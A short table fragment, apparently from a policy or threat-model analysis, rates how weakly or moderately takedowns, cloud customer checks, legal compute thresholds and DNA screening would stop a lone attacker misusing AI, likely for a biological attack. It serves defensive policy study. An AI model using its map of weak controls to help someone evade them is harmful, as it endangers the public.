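| Takedowns | None | Weak, mainly affecting casual users | None | None |
| Cloud customer checks | Moderate for large jobs | Weak, and only if he rents chips | None | None |
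| Legal compute thresholds | None at a scale he can afford | None | None | None |
| DNA screening and control of materials | Moderate if the attack needs materials | Moderate if the attack needs materials | Moderate if the attack needs materials | Moderate if the attack needs materials he can't get at work |
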